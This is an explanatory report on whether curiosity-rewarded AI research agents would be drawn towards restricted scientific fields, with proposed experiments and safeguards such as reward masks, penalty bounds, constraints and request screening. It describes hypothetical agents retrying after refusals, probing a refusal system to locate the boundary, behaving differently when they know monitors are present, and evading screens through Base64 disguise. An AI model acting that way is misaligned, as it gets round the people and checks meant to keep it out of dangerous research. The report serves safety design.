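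Existing safeguards may not always keep a research agent out of restricted fields. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, concludes that a safety check on a model's chat interface doesn't carry over to a research agent built on the same model. The agent can search the literature, run code and order materials, so it can do things the chat tests didn't cover. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), which describes a research assistant built from AI agents, also treats safety in science as a separate task. It notes that recognising malicious uses specific to a scientific field may need dedicated development.

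Finally, most current research agents have no curiosity reward, and even AutoDiscovery can explore a restricted field only if a user supplies the data.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can predict how much it would learn from results it has never seen. The argument that restricted fields would reliably attract a curious agent depends on this ability. The Plan2Explore agent made such forecasts for simulated movement, where new places resembled old ones. A general language model is trained on enough text about restricted sciences to identify open questions in them, so it could probably make a rough forecast too. A model like Evo 2, trained only on DNA sequences, is much less likely to be able to do so.

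They also disagree about the supply of permitted questions. The supply seems inexhaustible in science as a whole, but an agent assigned to a narrow subject, such as one family of proteins, could use up its permitted questions within a few thousand experiments, which automated laboratories can run. The risk therefore seems higher for a specialised agent working next to a restricted area than for a general agent that can choose from all of science.

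A third dispute is over how long a planner would keep trying after a refusal, which depends on whether it believes the rule could change. Under the biological-data proposal, rules would change during outbreaks and after regular reviews, so a well-informed planner would have good reason to check again.

The last dispute is whether an aversion learned in training would outweigh a curiosity reward. The evidence is weakest on this question because few agents have had both. An aversion of fixed strength could keep an agent out of a restricted field while permitted research still yields a high curiosity reward, but stop working as that reward falls and the restricted field's advantage grows.

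On balance, a restricted field would probably attract a planning agent that has a reward for learning, a narrow set of permitted questions and some knowledge of the field. If any of these conditions is missing, the attraction would probably be weak or brief.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a restricted scientific field attracts a curious research agent. The closest is *From Curiosity to Competence*, which used grid worlds containing fatal dangers and suggests that safe exploration could come from balancing a search for information with a drive to stay in control. But an agent in those worlds could enter the dangerous places and experience the consequences, whereas a research agent is supposed never to enter a restricted field.

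Researchers could test this question directly, without any dangerous science, by building a simulated laboratory with ten invented fields. Nine would have hidden laws that an agent could discover by experiment, all equally hard to learn, and the tenth would produce random results. In each run, the program would restrict one of the nine at random. Over many runs, any preference for the restricted field would have to come from the restriction and not from the subject.

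The restriction would take a different form in different groups of runs:

- The agent gets no data on the field before the test, and every request for data returns the same refusal.
- The laboratory refuses every experiment in the field, and no earlier results exist.
- The agent learns the field thoroughly first, and then receives a rule against using it.
- The agent starts out ignorant of the field and receives a rule against studying it, but nothing stops it from breaking the rule.

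A comparison group would face the same ten fields with no restriction. Both groups would include agents with each of the four rewards in the first table and agents with no curiosity reward. To separate planning from habit, half of the curious agents would estimate rewards in advance and the other half would learn only from rewards they had received.

The researchers would mainly measure which fields the agent chooses when all of them are equally useful for its task. An indifferent agent would choose the restricted field first in about one run in ten. Over 200 runs, that is about 20 first choices, give or take 4, so 40 would be very hard to attribute to chance. The researchers would then keep counting attempts to enter the restricted field as the agent exhausted the permitted ones. They could also measure how strong the attraction is by offering task reward for staying away and raising the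 offer until the agent accepted.

Some runs should replace the ten fields with 100, or add new permitted fields faster than the agent can exhaust them. Others should use a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, with the restricted field described as harmless in half of them and dangerous in the rest. The researchers should rely on records of the agents' actions instead of the agents' explanations, and vary whether the agents know someone is watching. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a study in which monitors became less reliable when agents knew about them, and giving the monitors more information didn't make up for the loss.

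If the attraction is real and reliable, planning agents will try the restricted field more often as they have less left to learn in the permitted fields. They will also choose it more often than the random field, and this difference will disappear when the researchers remove the curiosity reward. The group that learned the restricted field beforehand should show little interest in it, because it has nothing left to discover there. If that group tries the field just as often, the agents are reacting to the prohibition rather than to their own ignorance. If the planning agents stop after a few refusals and don't return even when they have nothing left to learn in the permitted fields, the results don't support a reliable attraction.

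## Can a curiosity reward be made to leave a field alone?

Designers can make a curiosity reward leave a field alone if the program that computes the reward can recognise the field. They can pay nothing for what the agent finds there, charge it for going in, or block the actions that lead there. They can also weight novelty by what people find interesting, which needs no list of forbidden subjects but gives weaker protection. (Letting a trusted party do the exploring, as Mentee does, is a further option.)

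### Paying nothing inside the field

The simplest change is a mask, which multiplies the curiosity reward by 0 inside the restricted field and by 1 everywhere else. In the building with nine open rooms and a closed one, a first visit to the closed room then earns 0 instead of 1. A repeat visit to an open room always earns something, even if only 0.01, so visiting the closed room always earns less than visiting an open one.

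However, a mask gives the agent no reason to stay out of the closed room. Suppose the room is a shortcut to a new, permitted corridor that gives a reward of 4.7 on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward is worth 4.6 to an agent that gets there in two steps through the room, and 2.8 to one that takes a 50-step detour. A planner that expects this reward will go through the room. A research agent could likewise run a forbidden experiment because it was the fastest way to a permitted discovery.

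Designers also have to decide whether the mask applies to places or to subjects. Suppose a permitted experiment gives one bit of information about a permitted question and one bit about a restricted one. With a mask on places, the agent gets a reward for both bits, because the experiment took place outside the field. If the mask is on subjects, the agent gets a reward only for the bit about the permitted question. This requires a reward such as information gain, which a program can calculate separately for each question. Counts and random network distillation (RND) only measure how unfamiliar an observation is, so they can't separate the two bits.

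### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty of 2 for entering the closed room would send the agent on the detour. To deter an agent in every case, designers need to know the most that curiosity could ever pay it. A count-based bonus of β/√N is never more than β, so the discounted total over a lifetime is at most

β + γβ + γ²β + … = β / (1 − γ)

With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 100. An agent that stays out earns at least 0, so, ignoring task reward, any penalty above 100 outweighs everything the agent could gain by entering, including bonuses in new places reachable only through the field. A penalty of slightly more than β for each step inside would be simpler, but the agent might still cross the field to reach new places on the other side.

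To earn the full 100, the agent would have to see something completely new at every step forever. If the field is a single room, all its future bonuses are worth only about 16.4, so a smaller penalty can keep the agent out for a while. Suppose the penalty is 10, applied once at the door. After 100 visits to each open room, going in would earn about 7 more in bonuses than staying outside, so the agent stays out. The difference grows to about 15 after 10,000 visits to each, and the agent goes in despite the penalty.

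The bound depends on the reward formula and on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999 it is ten times as high, and without discounting there is no bound at all. For γ = 0.99, the bounds for some common rewards are:

| Curiosity reward | Most it can pay per step | Most it can pay over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus, β = 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Pseudo-count bonus with the Atari settings | 0.5 | 50 |
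| Surprise, clipped at 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Surprise, not clipped | No limit | No limit |

Surprise grows without limit as an event's probability approaches zero. An event with a probability of one in a million gives a reward of 13.8, and each picture on a screen of 200 random pixels gives about 139. The reward for a single look at that screen would outweigh a penalty of 101.

A planner's forecast may still limit how much surprise it can expect. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* points out that the surprise an agent expects equals the entropy of its forecast. With four possible observations, expected surprise is at most 1.39 per step, or 139 over a lifetime. But experiments can have a vast number of possible results, which raises the limit, and if the model is wrong, the agent may receive far more surprise than it expected.

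Clipping the curiosity reward makes it bounded again. *CDE* caps it at a fraction of the task reward. With a cap like this, designers could remove the curiosity reward from a restricted field by giving no task reward there. RND also needs a cap because of its normalisation.

The calculation also assumes that the agent has information about the penalty before it enters the field. An agent that learns only from rewards it has received must enter at least once to get that information. If a single experiment in the field could do serious harm, designers would have to include the penalty in a planner's reward calculations in advance.

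### Setting a limit instead of a price

A constrained decision process keeps rewards and costs separate. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. For a research agent, each forbidden experiment could have a cost of 1. If d = 0, the limit rules out any policy that might run a forbidden experiment, however much curiosity reward it would earn. If d = 0.1, an agent that runs one forbidden experiment in every ten projects still meets the limit.

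Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty that rises automatically as long as the agent exceeds it. Designers don't have to calculate a bound, but the agent may exceed the limit many times before the penalty is large enough. Most methods for constrained decision processes don't ensure safety during learning, As and colleagues note.

The agent's estimates of future costs can also be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that this leads agents to explore unsafe regions too much. Its remedy resembles a count-based bonus with the sign reversed. The method records high-cost regions and uses pseudo-counts to add a cost when the agent gets close to them. It can add this cost only for dangers the agent has already encountered.

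Curiosity and constraints can work well together when the penalties are clear. In a small test in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent had to reach a target while avoiding certain states. With an exploration bonus, it reached the target and avoided those states, but without the bonus it still hadn't reached the target after 1,000 rounds of training.

The strictest option is a filter that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect. For example, a laboratory could refuse to run certain experiments, whatever the agent's reward. According to As and colleagues, designers can add such filters to almost any learning algorithm, but the filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad. A filter also leaves the curiosity reward unchanged, so a planner may keep looking for a way around it, as it would at the locked door. Adding a mask would remove most of the incentive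 to look.

### Exploring outwards from what is safe

Designers don't always know in advance which actions are dangerous. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method for problems where even one bad trial is unacceptable. One example is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for people with spinal injuries, since a bad pattern can be painful.

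Each setting x has an unknown score, and a trial is safe if the score is at least some threshold h. SafeOpt starts with one or more settings that it knows to be safe. It also assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so that the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If ℓ is the lowest plausible score at x, another setting x′ must be safe whenever

ℓ − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h

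With h = 0, ℓ = 0.6 and L = 2, every setting within 0.3 of x is safe. Each trial narrows the range of plausible scores, which can prove more settings safe. SafeOpt tries the setting with the most uncertain score among the safe settings that might have the best score or help prove others safe.

SafeOpt can't cross a region of unsafe settings, so if the best setting lies on the other side, it will never find it. Sui and colleagues prove only that, with high probability, SafeOpt finds nearly the best setting it can reach safely.

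*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) replaces SafeOpt's exploration rule with one based on information gain. The program chooses the safe trial expected to reveal the most about whether some other setting is safe. A trial scores almost nothing if it concerns a setting whose safety is already clear.

Bottero and colleagues tested the program on 100 randomly generated problems with two variables, running 100 trials on each. It proved at least as much of the space safe as SafeOpt's exploration rule did with any value of L they tried, and it did about as well as a variant of that rule that doesn't need L. Depending on the method, between one and five in 10,000 trials were unsafe. The problems matched the program's assumptions about how scores vary, and the researchers warn that the safety guarantee depends on those assumptions.

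*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) extends the information-based approach from mapping the safe settings to finding the best one. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a version of SafeOpt to tune a wireless network's coverage. ActSafe applies a similar idea to agents that learn from images. It chooses the policy with the most uncertain results among those that would be safe under every plausible model of the world. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to pursuing the task reward.

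These methods would need a major change before they could keep an agent out of a restricted field. They are designed to expand the safe set, and the most informative safe trials are usually near its edge. This helps a robot learn how fast it can move, but it would reward a research agent for gathering information about the restricted field and gradually approaching it. Designers would have to fix the boundary and reward only what the agent learns about the permitted side. The methods also assume that similar settings have similar scores, which is doubtful in research because a harmless experiment and a dangerous one may differ by a single ingredient.

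### Weighting novelty by human interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, which is that an agent rewarded for learning progress can spend its time indefinitely on trivial variations, such as arranging silverware in slightly new ways. OMNI gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It then chooses tasks at random, with higher weights for those where the agent is making progress, and multiplies the weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001.

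One test of OMNI used a simplified 2D version of Minecraft with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. Across three environments, OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. A later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also writes new tasks and has a language model compare each one with similar earlier tasks before accepting it.

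*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to exploration. A model that takes images and text as input picks the more interesting of two images from the environment. A smaller network learns to predict these choices, and the agent's reward combines that network's output with the disagreement among several prediction models.

Both methods are weak because interesting subjects aren't always permitted. People write a lot about epidemics and nuclear weapons, so a language model asked what people find interesting might steer an agent towards a restricted field. Designers could instead ask the model which subjects are both interesting and allowed, but it would then be classifying forbidden topics.

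Any multiplier above zero also becomes less effective as the agent expects to learn less from the other fields. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 equally promising fields in proportion to how much it expects to learn from each, but the figure for one restricted field is multiplied by 0.001. At first the agent chooses that field about once in a million times. If the expected learning in the other 999 fields falls to a thousandth of its starting value while the restricted field's stays the same, the agent chooses the restricted field once in a thousand times.

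### How research agents screen topics

Developers of current research agents mostly rely on screening. *SafeScientist* describes a system that checks the user's request, the discussion among its agents, their use of laboratory tools and the finished paper. The researchers also built a benchmark of 240 risky research tasks in six fields, from physics to medicine. The benchmark includes tasks where the user clearly intends harm, the harmful purpose is hidden, the harm would be accidental, or the work itself is hazardous.

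They compared the system with two other research agents on 20 of the biology tasks. The language model GPT-4o rated the safety of the results from 1 to 5, and each refusal counted as a 5.

| System | Tasks refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without request screening | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with request screening | 90% | 4.83 |

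With screening, SafeScientist refused 18 of the 20 tasks. The average score was 4.83, so the other two tasks must have averaged about 3.3, the same as the average without screening. The improvement from 3.30 to 4.83 therefore came entirely from refusals. All the tasks were risky, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the system would refuse harmless research.

The request screen rejected 87% of the risky tasks in their original wording but only 54% when the researchers disguised them in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of characters. In tests with simulated laboratory tools, a monitor raised the share of safe tool use from 5.8% to 47.5% when the instructions were malicious and from 43.3% to 50% when they were not, which left about half the uses unsafe.

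*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a much better result for Google's research assistant, which includes safety among its default criteria for hypotheses. The developers gave it 1,200 adversarial research goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones, and it passed every check. If the adversarial goals were a random sample of real attempts, a true failure rate of up to about 0.25% would be consistent with that result. Real attackers also adapt, and because Google hasn't published the goals, outsiders can't judge how difficult they were.

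Both sets of tests used goals that came from outside the system. An agent with a curiosity reward might choose a restricted subject on its own, so screening the user's request would miss it. Developers would have to screen every experiment the agent proposes.

### A scientist without goals

Another approach is to build a system that has no reward for exploring. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Training would aim at accurate probabilities and wouldn't depend on how the answers affect the world. To prevent the system from influencing events through its predictions, its developers could have it answer as if it didn't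 exist.

Such a system could still suggest informative experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. Without a curiosity reward, the system would have no incentive to enter a restricted field.

A laboratory could easily turn the system into an agent by asking which experiment to run next, running it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and give the example of someone who asks how to build a new weapon and feeds back what happens at each step. Even without harmful intent, a laboratory that always ran the most informative experiment would behave much like an agent rewarded for information gain, and the forbidden experiment on children and language would still rank high.

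Bengio and colleagues reply that guardrails, security measures and laws would have to prevent such use. An ordinary research agent would also need those protections. The advantage of Scientist AI is that a person can stop the process before each experiment, but laboratories that want faster results will be tempted to automate that step.

### Edges, inferences and warning labels

Most of these methods need a boundary, and few scientific subjects have a sharp one. SafeScientist's request screen partly allows for this by warning about research that is risky but still worth exploring, instead of rejecting it. If the agent is unsure where the boundary is, a large penalty will make it avoid many permitted experiments nearby. For example, if an experiment has a 1% chance of counting as restricted, a penalty of 101 lowers its expected reward by 1.01, which is more than the largest bonus the experiment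 itself could earn. This buffer around the restricted field is useful if the field is very dangerous, but in a subject such as virology it could rule out a lot of valuable work.

A series of permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden result. Tang and colleagues describe users who ask an agent for harmless components and then combine them for a harmful purpose. A curious agent could do the same without intending harm if it learned something from each step. Checking whole projects instead of single experiments would help if the checker kept a record of earlier work and could recognise a dangerous combination.

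An agent can learn about a field without entering it. In the language example, permitted studies of deaf children could supply most of the answer. If the restriction is meant to protect children, learning the answer this way is welcome. But if the answer itself is dangerous, as it might be for a pathogen, keeping the agent out of the field isn't enough. A mask on subjects removes the reward for inferring such an answer, but the agent may still infer it during other work. Developers could regularly test what the agent knows about the field, as Evo 2's developers did with the excluded viruses, and restrict more of the surrounding research if it knows too much.

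Stating the boundary can also reveal information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an "attention hazard", in which pointing out a dangerous idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many options to consider, and a warning shows which are most promising. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can suggest that it is valuable. A detailed list of restricted experiments could have this effect on anyone who reads it, and a planner rewarded for information might treat the list as evidence that there is something to learn.

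Developers could keep the list on a separate system and have it return only refusals. But an agent that can make unlimited proposals could still work out where the boundary is. If 1,000 experiments are arranged from harmless to dangerous, ten well-chosen proposals are enough to find the first one the system refuses. Limiting the number of proposals and having people review repeated refusals would make this harder. A mask on subjects would also remove the agent's reward for finding the boundary, but it wouldn't deter a person using the agent to look for it.
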